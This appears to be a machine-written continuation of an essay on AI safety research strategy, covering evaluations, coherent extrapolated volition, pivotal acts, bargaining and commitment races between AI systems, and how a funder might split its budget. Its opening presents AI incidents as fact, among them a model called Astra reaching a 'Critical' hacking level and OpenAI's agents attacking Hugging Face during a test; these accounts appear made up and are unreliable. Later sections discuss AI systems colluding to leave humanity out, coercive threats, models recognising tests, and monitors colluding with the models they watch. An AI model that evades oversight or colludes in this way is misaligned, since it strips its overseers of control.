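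Evaluation results sometimes lead to action. After OpenAI found that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability, it encrypted the model's files, restricted its early use inside the company and extended its monitoring to outside customers. It also paused work that did not yet meet the new rules. Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, but a new estimate reduces risk only if the company also does something differently.

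How much a test reduces risk depends on how often it detects danger and how often the developer acts on the result. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, the test detects danger 60% of the time, and the developer holds back half of the models that fail. The risk of releasing a dangerous model falls from 10% to 7%. A better test that detects danger 90% of the time would reduce it to 5.5%. With the original test, a developer that held back 90% of failing models would reduce it to 4.6%. Where developers often ignore bad results, rules that make them respond may therefore reduce risk more than better tests. Competition makes responding harder, because a developer that delays a failing model may lose customers to one that never tested its own.

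Testing can also cause harm. The July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face centred on difficult hacking exercises, which shows that an evaluation of a dangerous ability can turn into an attack if it is badly isolated. A developer that trains its model until it passes a test may also teach it to recognise the test, in which case the test would no longer detect the danger that remains.

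## Designing the goals of a single dominant AI

Evaluations can show what a system tends to do, but somebody still has to decide what it should do. A rough answer is good enough for an ordinary product, because the developer can change it when customers complain, but a system with decisive power might keep its first goal permanently. Research on what that goal should be depends on a unipolar scenario for its value more than any other agenda does.

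### Why a list of good principles isn't enough

Suppose a government tells a dominant system to maximise the number of years people live in good health. The system bans motorbikes and mountaineering. Its goal doesn't include freedom or fun, so it will give up any amount of either for one more healthy year. If it ran only one city, residents could move away, and the council could change the goal after a bad year. But the omission will last as long as the system does if nobody can overrule it.

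Adding freedom to the goal still leaves out other things people value. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, points out in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) that human psychology contains hundreds of drives. Even if programmers could transfer ten of them into a machine, it would disregard the rest.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom similarly argues that people today probably make moral mistakes. No ethical theory has the support of most philosophers, so most philosophers must be wrong. Medieval crowds enjoyed watching torture, and people in the American South accepted slavery less than two centuries ago. A dominant system built to their standards would have preserved those practices. Bostrom therefore favours "indirect normativity", which means giving the system a way to work out the right goal instead of the goal itself.

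The simplest approach is to tell the system to do whatever is morally right. But "morally right" may have no single meaning, and doing the right thing might demand sacrifices that nobody wants to make. Bostrom considers a fallback in which the system does what people would want on reflection if the instruction has no clear meaning, and shuts down if that fails too. He also thinks a reliable design matters more than a perfect one, because a system that can recognise its own flaws can correct them.

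### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's proposal for working out what people would want on reflection starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A. The diamond is in box B. Handing Fred box A would respect his decision but not what Yudkowsky calls his volition, which is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies this idea to all of humanity. The system predicts what people would want if they:

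1. knew more, as when Fred learns which box holds the diamond;
2. thought faster, so that somebody planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would find the easy way;
3. were more like the people they wish they were. Fred wants to kill Steve because he hates him, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and with less hatred he would be horrified by the plan. The murder doesn't count as part of his volition;
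4. had grown up further together, since people change their minds by talking to each other and not only by thinking alone.

The system then acts only where the predicted wishes agree. The strength and clarity of a wish count as well as the number of people who hold it, so this isn't a majority vote. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. If the smaller group cared ten times as much, for example, its total would be 100, against 60 for the larger group.

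Yudkowsky also wanted the system to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose it predicts an 80% chance that people's distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. It shouldn't fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes. If the predictions become too chaotic, the system should stop and call a programmer, or shut down.

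Later in the same essay, he had second thoughts about these rules, because requiring wide agreement for every change might make it too hard to undo the programmers' early mistakes. He wanted CEV to be only a starting point, a way of asking humanity what should come next. The answer might be a constitution, a different AI or no AI at all.

That makes the proposal more modest, but the starting point still matters. The system needs some definition of "what Fred would want" before it can ask Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, for a better one. Yudkowsky accepts that different starting definitions might lead to different final answers, each best by its own standard. After years of education, Fred could have opinions about how to design an AI, but those opinions might depend on how he was educated.

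Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted future before the system acts and answer only yes or no. But a good future might still look appalling. An American from 1800 who saw the year 2000 might have been glad that slavery was gone but shocked by interracial marriage. A judge could therefore block moral progress, though without one, nobody would catch a programming error that kills everyone.

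### Whose wishes count, and how to combine them

*Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, from Arbital, an online reference work that Yudkowsky helped write, proposes starting the extrapolation with everyone now alive. It leaves out animals and the dead on the grounds that living people can include them if they would want to on reflection. It also treats "everyone alive" as an obvious group for people to agree on, because any narrower group invites a fight over who belongs to it.

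A reader's comment on the page disputes this. A rich person could argue for weights that reflect current influence, and somebody with many children could argue for counting future generations. Equal weights would also deprive researchers, investors and regulators, whose cooperation the project needs, of most of their influence. The reader suggests that if the aim is to prevent conflict, a more natural approach would be to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to fight. That probably better describes what powerful people would accept, though it is harder to defend as fair.

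People's wishes will also conflict. Arbital says the system should leave people alone when they disagree about something like pizza toppings. For conflicts that matter more, it mentions Bostrom's parliamentary model, in which delegates for each view bargain over decisions. A small group that cares intensely about animals could use most of its influence to protect them, and would probably succeed if few others gained much from hurting them.

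The result depends heavily on what happens if the delegates can't agree. In Bostrom's original version, one delegate picked at random then gets to decide everything. Thomas Cederborg noticed a disastrous flaw in this, which Yudkowsky acknowledged in a 2023 note. Suppose 99% of people want a good world, worth 1 to them, and 1% want to torment everybody else, which is worth −100 to the victims. If bargaining fails, the majority can expect

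0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

The people threatened by the 1% would value a world in which they get nothing at 0, so they would do better to hand over everything in return for a promise not to hurt them. The 1% could then take the entire future without a majority on any issue. If failed bargaining instead left the world as it was, the 1% would have no such threat, but anyone who benefited from the existing arrangement could block changes to it.

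Arbital also describes a safeguard for the project's contributors, who may worry that most of humanity would choose something terrible even on reflection, such as keeping artificial people as slaves. The system would work out everyone's CEV, then use the contributors' own extrapolated wishes to determine whether they would approve the result, yes or no. If they would reject it, the system tries again, leaving out any part of a person's will that would lead them to ignore everyone else if they had the power to. If the contributors would reject that too, the system shuts down. This protects against a cruel majority, but it gives the people who built the system a veto, and outsiders would have to trust them not to use it selfishly.

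### Not a goal for the first system

Even in 2004, Yudkowsky worried less about choosing a good goal than about whether programmers could give a system the goal they had chosen. A system trained to make people smile, for example, might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. But he also described CEV as his plan at the time for what a superintelligence should do.

The Arbital page on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) recommends it only for a later system, built by people already very confident that they can align an AI to a complicated target. CEV requires the machine to act on its own without limit, and even phrases like "know more" are hard to define. If powerful AI is 20 years away or less, the page advises starting with an AI that carries out a limited task. People could meanwhile agree to pursue CEV once the immediate danger has passed.

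Yudkowsky writes more bluntly in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that human values are too complicated to teach a system on the first try. He thinks building a corrigible system is somewhat more promising but still looks unworkable. By then he was asking for much less than an ideal future, and would have accepted a system that completed one crucial task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

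*Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* gives a more optimistic reason for postponing the choice of goal. Developers will probably build the first such systems to follow instructions and check what their users mean, so nobody will need a precise account of human values beforehand. The system could also help people keep it aligned as it improves. But until the goal is chosen, whoever gives the instructions will have enormous power.

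### One act to end the danger

The crucial task Yudkowsky had in mind was a pivotal act, a single action that uses an early powerful AI to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines the term more broadly, as an event that secures a win or makes one far more likely.

*AGI Ruin* argues that such an act is needed because the technology will spread. Yudkowsky expects that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to. A careful leader that does nothing about them only delays the disaster. Suppose each of the five has a 5% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance of getting through ten years without one is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If regulation cut each developer's yearly risk to 0.5%, the chance would rise to 78%, but over a hundred years it would fall back to about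 8%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why Yudkowsky wants to end the risk, not just reduce it.

His usual example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. He says he wouldn't actually do this, because hunting down every chip safely would be needlessly hard. He uses the example to show roughly how powerful the system would have to be. He thinks no weak and obviously safe system could do the job, because if one could, people could probably already do it without AI.

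One commenter on Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* suggests a gentler act: using AI to create fast-running emulations of the best human thinkers, who could then watch AI projects around the world and step in before anything dangerous happened. In the discussion of *pivotal acts means something specific*, several people stress that delaying everyone by a few years isn't enough without a plan for using those years.

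### Whether planning such an act makes things worse

Critch accepts that a safe first AI wouldn't stop somebody else from building an unsafe one. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) he denies that the first developer should therefore shut the others down by force. He argues that long before a company has such a system, it will probably have produced surprising abilities that it can demonstrate to influential outsiders, who can then help to regulate everyone. He agrees that humanity should develop ways of destroying dangerous hardware in an emergency, but he objects to AI developers planning to do it themselves.

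His main worry is about the years before the act. Staff move between companies, so rivals will learn of the plan, fear an attack, and take more risks to build a powerful system first. The company will need employees who are willing to break into other people's property, and it may come to distrust them. If it gets a powerful system, it will feel pressure to use it quickly, before its rivals can defend themselves.

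The plan could start a race. Suppose two equally matched developers each value coming first at 100 and coming second at 60. By skipping safety tests, one of them can raise its chance of winning from 50% to 70%, but it then runs a 10% risk of a catastrophe, which it values at 0.

| Skips the tests? | Second place worth 60 | Second place worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| No | 80 | 50 |
| Yes | 79.2 | 63 |

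Being careful is slightly better for a developer if the loser can stay in business, but skipping the tests is clearly better if the winner will shut the loser down, even for a developer that would never attack anyone. This effect is strongest when developers are closely matched, as they were in late 2026, because a small gamble can then change who wins.

Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* proposes reaching the same result through many institutions. Several states and companies might each build part of an "AI immune system" that includes much better computer security and a network of devices that use electromagnetic pulses to disable machines running rogue AI. They would introduce each part separately and openly, so nobody would have to fear that one laboratory was about to change the whole world.

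Yudkowsky replied that this sounds less frightening only because it is vague. He asked who would control the devices, how they would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused. Another commenter doubted that anyone could make such a network secure, since software complicated enough to detect a rogue AI would probably be complicated enough for the AI to hack.

Other defenders of pivotal acts say that "humanity should do it" isn't a plan if nobody can persuade humanity. One compares Critch's caution to American regulators' early ban on some COVID-19 tests, which prevented harm from bad tests but allowed much more harm from the disease. The same commenter objects to making the subject taboo, because a rushed team that has never discussed pivotal acts openly is more likely to choose badly if one proves necessary.

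On the other side, a participant in the terminology discussion compares AI safety to nuclear power plant safety. Heroic firefighters can sometimes prevent a disaster, but most of the safety comes from many layers of protection that stop one failure from causing another.

Critch has the better argument about what developers should plan today. A plan to attack rivals does harm as soon as they suspect it, and helps only if the developer wins, its system is safe and the attack works. But Yudkowsky's questions apply to any scheme for stopping dangerous projects, including one run by governments. If one country refuses to join, the others must use force or live with the risk.

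### When rivals have goals of their own

A well-chosen goal directly addresses the cause of harm in a unipolar scenario, and only one developer has to adopt it. The main weakness is that the method may not work at all, because nobody knows how to build a system that predicts what humanity would want on reflection. The developer must also be willing to give up control, since a team that could install CEV could install its own wishes instead.

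A developer without close rivals can take its time. Bostrom imagines building a superintelligence out of many smaller agents that supervise each other, with each layer of supervisors half the size of the layer below. Since ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … adds up to 1, the supervisors at most double the computing power the system needs. He thinks a project without strong competitors could accept that, but in a competitive market needing the extra computing power would be a serious disadvantage.

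When several AI systems have comparable power, one developer's choice of goal has much less effect on the outcome. If ten systems each control a tenth of the world's resources and one follows CEV perfectly, the other nine still determine what happens to most of the world. That system also can't carry out a pivotal act against rivals that can defend themselves. A pivotal act is an attempt to make a multipolar world unipolar, at least in AI development, before the others catch up.

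Methods for combining preferences keep their value if many powerful AI systems exist. Five governments that share a system need a way to set its goals, and so does a company with customers in a hundred countries. The flaw Cederborg identified could appear in either case, because people who are willing to do terrible damage gain bargaining power whenever a failed negotiation might put them in charge.

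CEV may also give rivals a goal they can agree on. Yudkowsky imagines a team of al-Qaeda programmers who are afraid of getting their AI's goals wrong and ask what they would advise an atheist American in the same position. They can't tell him to follow the Qur'an, because he wouldn't listen, so they tell him to distrust his present opinions and take account of what everyone in the world would want on reflection. He would give them the same advice. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether projects this cautious would still find something to fight over, and most real rivals would be less cautious.

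Competing systems might also agree later to build a joint successor that pursues a mixture of their goals. Suppose two systems each control 50 units of resources, and a war between them would destroy 40 of the 100. Each can expect about 30 from fighting and 50 from a successor that gives their goals equal weight, so both gain by agreeing. If one is stronger, it can demand more weight for its own goals.

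Setting weights in this way endangers people because the weights reflect power, whereas CEV gives every living person a say. *AGI Ruin* predicts that 20 superintelligences with different goals would cooperate and leave humanity out. People who control no system would then depend on at least one of the negotiating systems caring about them. Developers would therefore need to build that concern into their systems before the negotiation starts. They may also find it easier to agree on a fair method early, while nobody knows whose wishes it will favour.

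## Bargaining and cooperation between AI systems

Even an AI system with a well-chosen goal needs a way to deal with an equally powerful rival that has a different goal. Two systems may both prefer a peaceful deal over a disputed territory and still fight, because neither can trust the other to keep the deal. Research on bargaining and cooperation tries to prevent such conflicts. Much of it would have no use if only one powerful system existed, so it is nearly the opposite bet from designing the goals of a single dominant AI.

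### Why systems that want peace might still fight

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) proposed a research field around four abilities. A self-driving car changing lanes in heavy traffic, for example, has to predict whether the driver beside it will make room (understanding) and signal that it is trying to move over (communication). The other driver may let it in only if it promises to keep moving across rather than stay in that lane (commitment). Traffic rules or road pricing could help all the drivers at once (institutions). Dafoe and colleagues expect many researchers to study agents that all want the same thing, and they want more work on mixed cases like this one, where the drivers all want to avoid a crash but each wants to get home first.

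*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) focuses on the worst failures of cooperation, such as wars and extortion. War destroys some of what the sides are fighting over, so there is usually a deal that both would prefer. Clifton uses the political scientist James Fearon's three explanations for why states fight anyway. They may not trust each other to keep a deal, they may have private information about their own strength and reasons to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to divide the prize.

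AI might help rivals avoid fighting over a prize they can't divide. Suppose two countries want a holy site worth 100 to each. Country A would win a war 70% of the time, and the war would do damage worth 20 to each side. On average, fighting is therefore worth 70 − 20 = 50 to A and 30 − 20 = 10 to B. If both trust a computer simulation of the war, they could run it once and give the site to the simulated winner. That is worth an average of 70 to A and 30 to B, because neither suffers the damage. But the loser must accept the result, and both countries must give the simulation honest information about their weapons. Clifton therefore considers broken promises and private information the most plausible causes of war between rational opponents.

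Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, cover a wider range of failures, which they divide according to what the agents want and whether people want them to cooperate:

- Miscoordination: agents with the same goal fail to work together. Two delivery robots from one company meet in a corridor and keep stepping to the same side.
- Conflict: agents with different goals fail to cooperate, as when two armies fight over the holy site.
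- Collusion: agents cooperate when people want them to compete, as when petrol stations' pricing agents keep prices high.

Aligning each agent with its principal prevents neither conflict nor collusion, as the prisoner's dilemma and the petrol stations showed.

### A safe improvement on going to war

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for what they call safe Pareto improvements, changes that leave nobody worse off no matter how the parties would otherwise have bargained.

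In their main example, the Demand Game, the invented countries Aliceland and Bobbesia both want a desert that contains oil. Each country lets a commission of experts decide whether to raise an army and whether to demand the desert. The first number in each cell is Aliceland's payoff, and the second is Bobbesia's.

| Aliceland ↓ / Bobbesia → | Army, demands | Army, refrains | No army, demands | No army, refrains |
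|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army, demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Army, refrains | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| No army, demands | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| No army, refrains | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

A country does better with an army than without one, whatever the other country does, so both commissions will raise armies. If both then demand the desert, they fight a war and each country gets −3. The countries could agree in advance to share the desert, but each may expect its own commission to win the whole desert, in which case neither would see sharing as an improvement.

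Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that the two countries change their commissions' instructions instead. Neither commission may raise an army. If both demand the desert without armies, the real result is a harmless 1 for each country, but the countries reward their commissions as if it were −3. The commissions therefore face this game:

| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Aliceland demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
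| Aliceland refrains | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

These are the same payoffs as in the top left of the original table, so the commissions should make the same choices as before. If they would have gone to war, they now both demand the desert without armies, and each country really gets 1 instead of −3. In every other case, each country gets what it would have gotten before. Neither country has to predict what the commissions will do or agree on what would be fair.

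The size of the gain depends on what the commissions do. If each demands the desert a quarter of the time, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, the old instructions carry a 1 in 16 chance of war, and the new ones raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

Each country must make its new instructions conditional on the other's, because an unarmed country would otherwise be easy to invade. For example, the instructions could tell the commission to raise an army and demand the desert unless the other country has given matching instructions. A country would then get at most 0 by breaking the arrangement and at least 0 by keeping it. This is a version of the program equilibrium that Tennenholtz studied.

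### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee depends on two assumptions about the commissions. One is that they never choose an option that is worse than some other option no matter what the other side does, and that removing such options doesn't change how they choose among the rest. This may be false if the commissions can make promises of their own or expect to meet again, because a commission might then stay unarmed in return for a later favour.

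The other assumption is that the commissions play two games the same way if the payoffs have the same structure. But names and context can affect how they play. A commission might be bolder about sending a president into the desert than about sending tanks, even if its own reward is the same.

Aliceland could also cheat by secretly telling its commission to use the real payoffs. With no armies involved, Aliceland then always does better by demanding the desert, getting 1 instead of 0 if Bobbesia also demands it and 2 instead of 1 if Bobbesia refrains. If Bobbesia's commission foresees this and still fears the invented −3, it will give way. Each country therefore needs to check which payoffs the other's commission is really using.

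Countries may also choose more aggressive delegates once failed negotiations are less dangerous. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, compares this to how insurance can make people careless. A country with tougher delegates may then get into a real war with a rival that never joined the arrangement. In its April 2026 research agenda, the group suggests that a party should join only if its counterpart makes the same demands it would have made without the arrangement. How to define and check this condition is still an open question.

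Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, show how to do without delegates who care about invented payoffs. Suppose two companies are in a dispute where each loses 9 if both insist on their claims and gains 3 if both yield. If only one insists, it gets 5 and the other gets 1. They agree to each write down "insist" or "yield" instead of acting, and then use money to give each company the payoff it would have gotten in the real dispute. Since they never fight, they always start with 6 between them. If both write "insist", each must still end up with −9, so they have to give away 24 to bring their total down to −18.

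Before playing, the companies sell an outsider the right to that 24. If the outsider expects each company to insist one time in six, this right is worth 24/36, or about 0.67. The companies share the sale price whatever happens, and neither has a new reason to insist, because each still loses 9 in a clash. This works only if money can replace the payoffs, which seems more realistic for companies than for countries at war.

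There may also be several safe improvements, each better for a different party, and the parties could fight over which one to use. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested 350,000 random two-player games and found that letting the players pay each other made safe improvements much more common. Payments also tended to make it harder to choose between improvements, because the players could then argue about the payments too.

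*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2024) offers a partial solution in which programs renegotiate after a deal fails. For example, one AI might demand half the say over a successor's values while another demands 80% and threatens to set off a doomsday device. If both programs can renegotiate, they can keep their demands and agree to struggle for control without the device. Under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each prefers to renegotiate, and each ends up with at least about what it would have gotten by giving in completely, which is a low guarantee but rules out the worst disasters.

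### What the work is worth among rivals

Research on bargaining and cooperation between AI systems directly addresses one of the main causes of harm in a world with many powerful AIs. Its methods should also be easier to adopt than many safety methods, because a country that uses a safe improvement gives up nothing if the assumptions behind it hold, whereas making an army corrigible may leave it weaker than its enemy.

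Some improvements need only one side to change its instructions. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, two robots share a resource. One has an incentive to steal it, so the other guards it, which slows both of them down. If the first robot's owner credibly forbids theft and adjusts that robot's goals, the second robot can stop guarding without new instructions. Every outcome then improves by at least 1 for both owners.

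A surrogate goal applies a similar idea to blackmail. Designers could build a system to object to something harmless, such as simulating clouds, as strongly as it objects to harming people. If threatening to simulate clouds is slightly easier, a blackmailer will do that instead of threatening people. If the system refuses to give in and the blackmailer carries out the threat, nobody is harmed. The system must give in to these threats exactly as often as it would have given in to threats against people. Giving in more often would attract more blackmail, and giving in less often would leave the blackmailer with a reason to threaten people.

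It is unclear whether any of this works outside theory. Most of these proposals need rivals to verify each other's instructions or goals, which interpretability tools can't yet do reliably. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) relaxes this requirement by considering promises that others can check after the game, such as promises to disarm. That could make the method usable sooner, as long as a system can't gain so much by cheating that being caught no longer matters.

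### What remains if one system dominates

A dominant system would probably run as many copies, and even copies that share one goal can duplicate each other's work. Suppose ten copies each pick one of ten urgent repairs at random. On average, they will cover only about 6.5 of the repairs. If the copies reason in exactly the same way, they might all pick the same one. Numbering the copies and the repairs, and assigning each copy the repair with its number, solves the problem.

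Research on miscoordination therefore still applies, including work on communication, shared conventions and predicting what other agents will do. So does work on small errors that spread from one agent to the next. Work on threats, surrogate goals and proving one's honesty to a rival isn't needed between the copies. A copy gains nothing by exaggerating its strength to another copy that wants the same outcome, and the copies don't need to search for changes that benefit everyone, because any change that benefits one benefits them all. But this assumes that the copies really share a goal. If their developer rewards each copy for its own department's results, they may compete for computing power much as companies would.

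Even if one AI system dominates, the people it serves will have different interests. If five governments share it, they have to bargain over what it does. A trusted dominant system could prevent broken promises by enforcing their agreements, but it couldn't tell them which agreement to choose. It could also change the rules for how people deal with each other. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) studies how someone who can change the rules can sometimes identify a better game for others without predicting how they will play the old game or the new one.

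The research may matter most before anyone becomes dominant. Suppose A and B have a dispute over resources worth 100. Each now has a 50% chance of winning a war, which would cost each side 20, so fighting is worth 30 to each. In two years, B's AI will be strong enough to take everything. B could promise A a permanent share of 40 and keep 60, which would be better for both than fighting now. But nothing will force B to keep the promise once it is dominant, so A has a reason to attack immediately. A would no longer have that reason if B could prove that its future system would honour the deal. Clifton thinks a single dominant actor would reduce the risk of conflict, but only once it is dominant.

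### Will capable systems solve bargaining themselves?

An AI system powerful enough to start a catastrophic war should also be good at game theory. It could use methods unavailable to human diplomats, such as letting a rival inspect a copy of it, or working with the rival to build a joint successor whose only goal is to carry out their treaty. Shulman doubts, for similar reasons, that competent systems would make reckless military commitments, and even the Center on Long-Term Risk expects AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default. If so, human researchers working on bargaining now may be duplicating work that AI will soon do better.

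The post series *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) questions this optimism. In one of the posts, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton argues that early systems might be able to start a destructive war before they can inspect a rival or redesign themselves to be easier to inspect. Even a system that could redesign itself might fall behind while it did so. And if a civilisation's willingness to fight depends on very complicated facts, proving it to outsiders may take more computation than anyone has available.

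Training could also make systems more prone to fight. If developers keep the agents that score highest relative to their opponents, an agent can succeed by hurting its opponent more than itself. This selection may produce spiteful agents, which are more willing to go to war.

Stronger promises don't help if the two sides promise incompatible things. *The Commitment Races problem*, a post by Kokotajlo (2019), explains why this might happen. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve. If both throw away their wheels at the same moment, they crash. AI systems could face a similar problem, since altering their own code may let them commit far more firmly than people can.

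Suppose two systems are dividing a resource, and each can lock its successor into demanding 60%. If each needs a day to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either finds out, and the demands add up to 120%. Each could promise to back down if the demands clash, but a rival that expected this would ask for more.

Commitments meant to enforce fairness can lead AIs into war. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that commit early on to punishing bullies but use different mathematical definitions of a fair division. When they meet years later, each regards the other's reasonable request as bullying.

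Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent systems that foresee this may not wait, because each gains individually by committing first, although all would benefit from thinking longer. They may therefore make their most important commitments while they still know very little. The argument applies only to agents that give in whenever doing so has better consequences from that point on, because such agents reward whoever threatens them first.

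Yudkowsky has proposed a way to avoid rewarding threats. Suppose two agents are dividing 10, and one considers 5 each fair. If the other demands 6, the first agent accepts with a probability just under 5/6. The other agent then gets slightly less than 5 on average, so it would do better by asking for 5. If both agents honestly think they deserve 6, this rule makes a deal fail about a third of the time, which is wasteful but much better than certain conflict. The rule offers less protection against an agent that has already committed itself to punishing every refusal.

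Human developers may also remove good options by accident. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of a company that forbids its AI from changing its own values without human approval. This is a sensible precaution against misalignment, but if a war killed everyone who could approve a change, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The group suggests an exception for surrogate goals when no human is available. A misaligned system might abuse that exception, so the proposal conflicts with corrigibility.

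The case for leaving questions about bargaining to AI is fairly strong for the deeper theory, since nobody needs to settle what counts as a fair division before building a powerful system. It is weaker for decisions that people will make first, such as which commitments an early system may make and how long it must wait before they become binding, because even a skilled negotiator can do little if its developers have already locked it into a bad position.

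### Cooperation at other people's expense

A safe Pareto improvement is safe only for the parties to it. Suppose the "war" in the Demand Game is a price war between two petrol stations. The owners would gladly replace it with something harmless to them, but drivers would lose the low prices. A method that spares two countries a real war could therefore also help two companies overcharge their customers. Hammond and colleagues also warn about collusion in safety schemes that set AI systems against each other, such as having one model monitor another.

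Some skills that help AI systems cooperate can also help them coerce each other. An agent that understands what a rival most fears can make a better peace offer or a more frightening threat. Dafoe and colleagues accept that some cooperative abilities are closely related to coercive ones, and that training an agent to cooperate may also teach it to coerce. Clifton adds that progress on credible commitments might make extortion more common, since it can make threats more believable, as readable code can.

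Societies already separate some useful commitments from dangerous ones. Courts enforce contracts to deliver goods, but they generally won't help a blackmailer make his threat credible by agreeing to imprison him if he doesn't carry it out. A company that hosts AI agents could enforce their agreements to trade and refuse to enforce their threats. Rival states have no authority above them to do this, so if they learn to make unbreakable promises, they will probably be able to make unbreakable threats too.

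## Dividing a research budget when the number of systems is unknown

Funders have to choose between research on bargaining, which is worth most if rival AI systems exist, and research on the goals of a dominant system, which is worth most if they don't. They have to make this choice before anyone knows whether there will be rivals. Funding only methods that work in both cases isn't always best, even though it seems safe.

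### Three agendas and one budget

Suppose a foundation can spend its budget on three agendas. Agenda A is useful in either scenario, as methods for designing good tests might be. Agenda B mainly helps if one system dominates, and agenda C mainly helps if there are several. The table shows what the foundation would achieve by spending its whole budget on any one of them. The numbers are invented.

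| Agenda | Value if unipolar | Value if multipolar | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (general) | 6 | 5 | 5 + p |
| B (unipolar) | 9 | 1 | 1 + 8p |
| C (multipolar) | 1 | 8 | 8 − 7p |

Here p is the probability of a unipolar scenario. The expected value is the sum of each scenario's value multiplied by its probability. For A, that is 6p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + p.

A beats C when 5 + p > 8 − 7p, which simplifies to p > 0.375. It beats B when 5 + p > 1 + 8p, which simplifies to p < 4/7, or about 0.571. So the foundation should choose A if it considers the two scenarios about equally likely, C if it is fairly confident of a multipolar world, and B if it is fairly confident of a unipolar one.

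Near these boundaries, the choice makes little difference on average but could make a large difference to the actual result. At p = 0.6, B is worth 5.8 on average and A is worth 5.6. But if the foundation chooses B and the world turns out to be multipolar, it achieves 1, when it could have achieved 5 with A or 8 with C.

Regret is the gap between what a choice achieves and what the best choice for that scenario would have achieved. A's regret is 3 in either scenario. B's is 7 if the world is multipolar, and C's is 8 if it is unipolar. The foundation could also split its money between B and C. If it gives B a share b, its regret is 8(1 − b) in a unipolar world and 7b in a multipolar one. These are equal, at about 3.7, when b is 8/15 (about 53%). Choosing A therefore protects better against regret than the best mix of the two specialised agendas.

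Minimising regret makes sense for a foundation that has no idea what p is, but less sense for one with good evidence about p, because the calculation doesn't use probabilities. At p = 0.95, choosing A over B would lower the expected value from 8.6 to just under 6 to guard against an outcome with a 1 in 20 chance.

A general agenda also has to work well enough in both scenarios. Suppose A were worth only 4 in each. It would never be the best choice, because whatever p is, either B or C is worth at least 4.7. Its largest regret would be 5, which is higher than that of the mix of B and C.

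### Why it makes sense to spread the money

So far we have assumed that the last euro spent on an agenda achieves as much as the first. If so, uncertainty about p gives the foundation no reason to divide its money if it wants the highest expected value. The expected value of a divided budget is a weighted average of what the whole budget would achieve on each agenda, which can't be higher than the value of spending it all on the best one.

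Spreading the money makes sense because returns usually diminish. The first researchers in a field can pick the most promising problems, and later ones take what is left. If the value of each agenda grows as the square root of the money spent on it, a quarter of the budget achieves half as much as the whole budget would.

An agenda with expected value v that receives a share s of the budget contributes v√s, so additional money adds value at a rate of v/(2√s). At the best split, this rate is the same for all three agendas, because otherwise the foundation could gain by moving money from one to another. Each share must therefore be proportional to v².

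At p = 0.5, the expected values are 5.5, 5 and 4.5, and their squares are 30.25, 25 and 20.25. The best shares are therefore about 40% for A, 33% for B and 27% for C. This split is worth about 8.7, compared with 5.5 for giving everything to A. It also does fairly well in either world. It achieves 9.5 if the world is unipolar and 7.9 if it is multipolar, compared with 10.9 and 9.5 for the best possible split for that world.

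| Probability of a unipolar scenario | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28% | 1% | 71% |
| 0.2 | 35% | 9% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| 0.8 | 36% | 58% | 6% |
| 1 | 31% | 69% | under 1% |

A foundation that was certain of a unipolar world would still give A, the general agenda, nearly a third of its money, so the reason to spread funding is diminishing returns rather than doubt about the future. Doubt greatly changes how the rest is divided between B and C, but A's share always stays between 28% and 40%. Because A is general, it gets steady funding, which is useful to a field that needs years to train people.

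The exact percentages hardly matter near the best split. At p = 0.5, three equal shares would lose less than half a percent of the total value, so a foundation could spend months refining its estimates and gain almost nothing.

The square root overstates the value of small grants because it makes the first euro extremely productive, whereas real projects have a minimum size. If the budget is €1 million and C's share is 6%, C's €60,000 might not pay for one experienced researcher for a year, and the foundation would do better to give that money to A or B.

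### Money and time from elsewhere

The calculation treats the foundation as the only funder, but companies also pay for a lot of safety research. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists 14 publications from Google DeepMind, including work on interpretability and on testing whether models can act stealthily.

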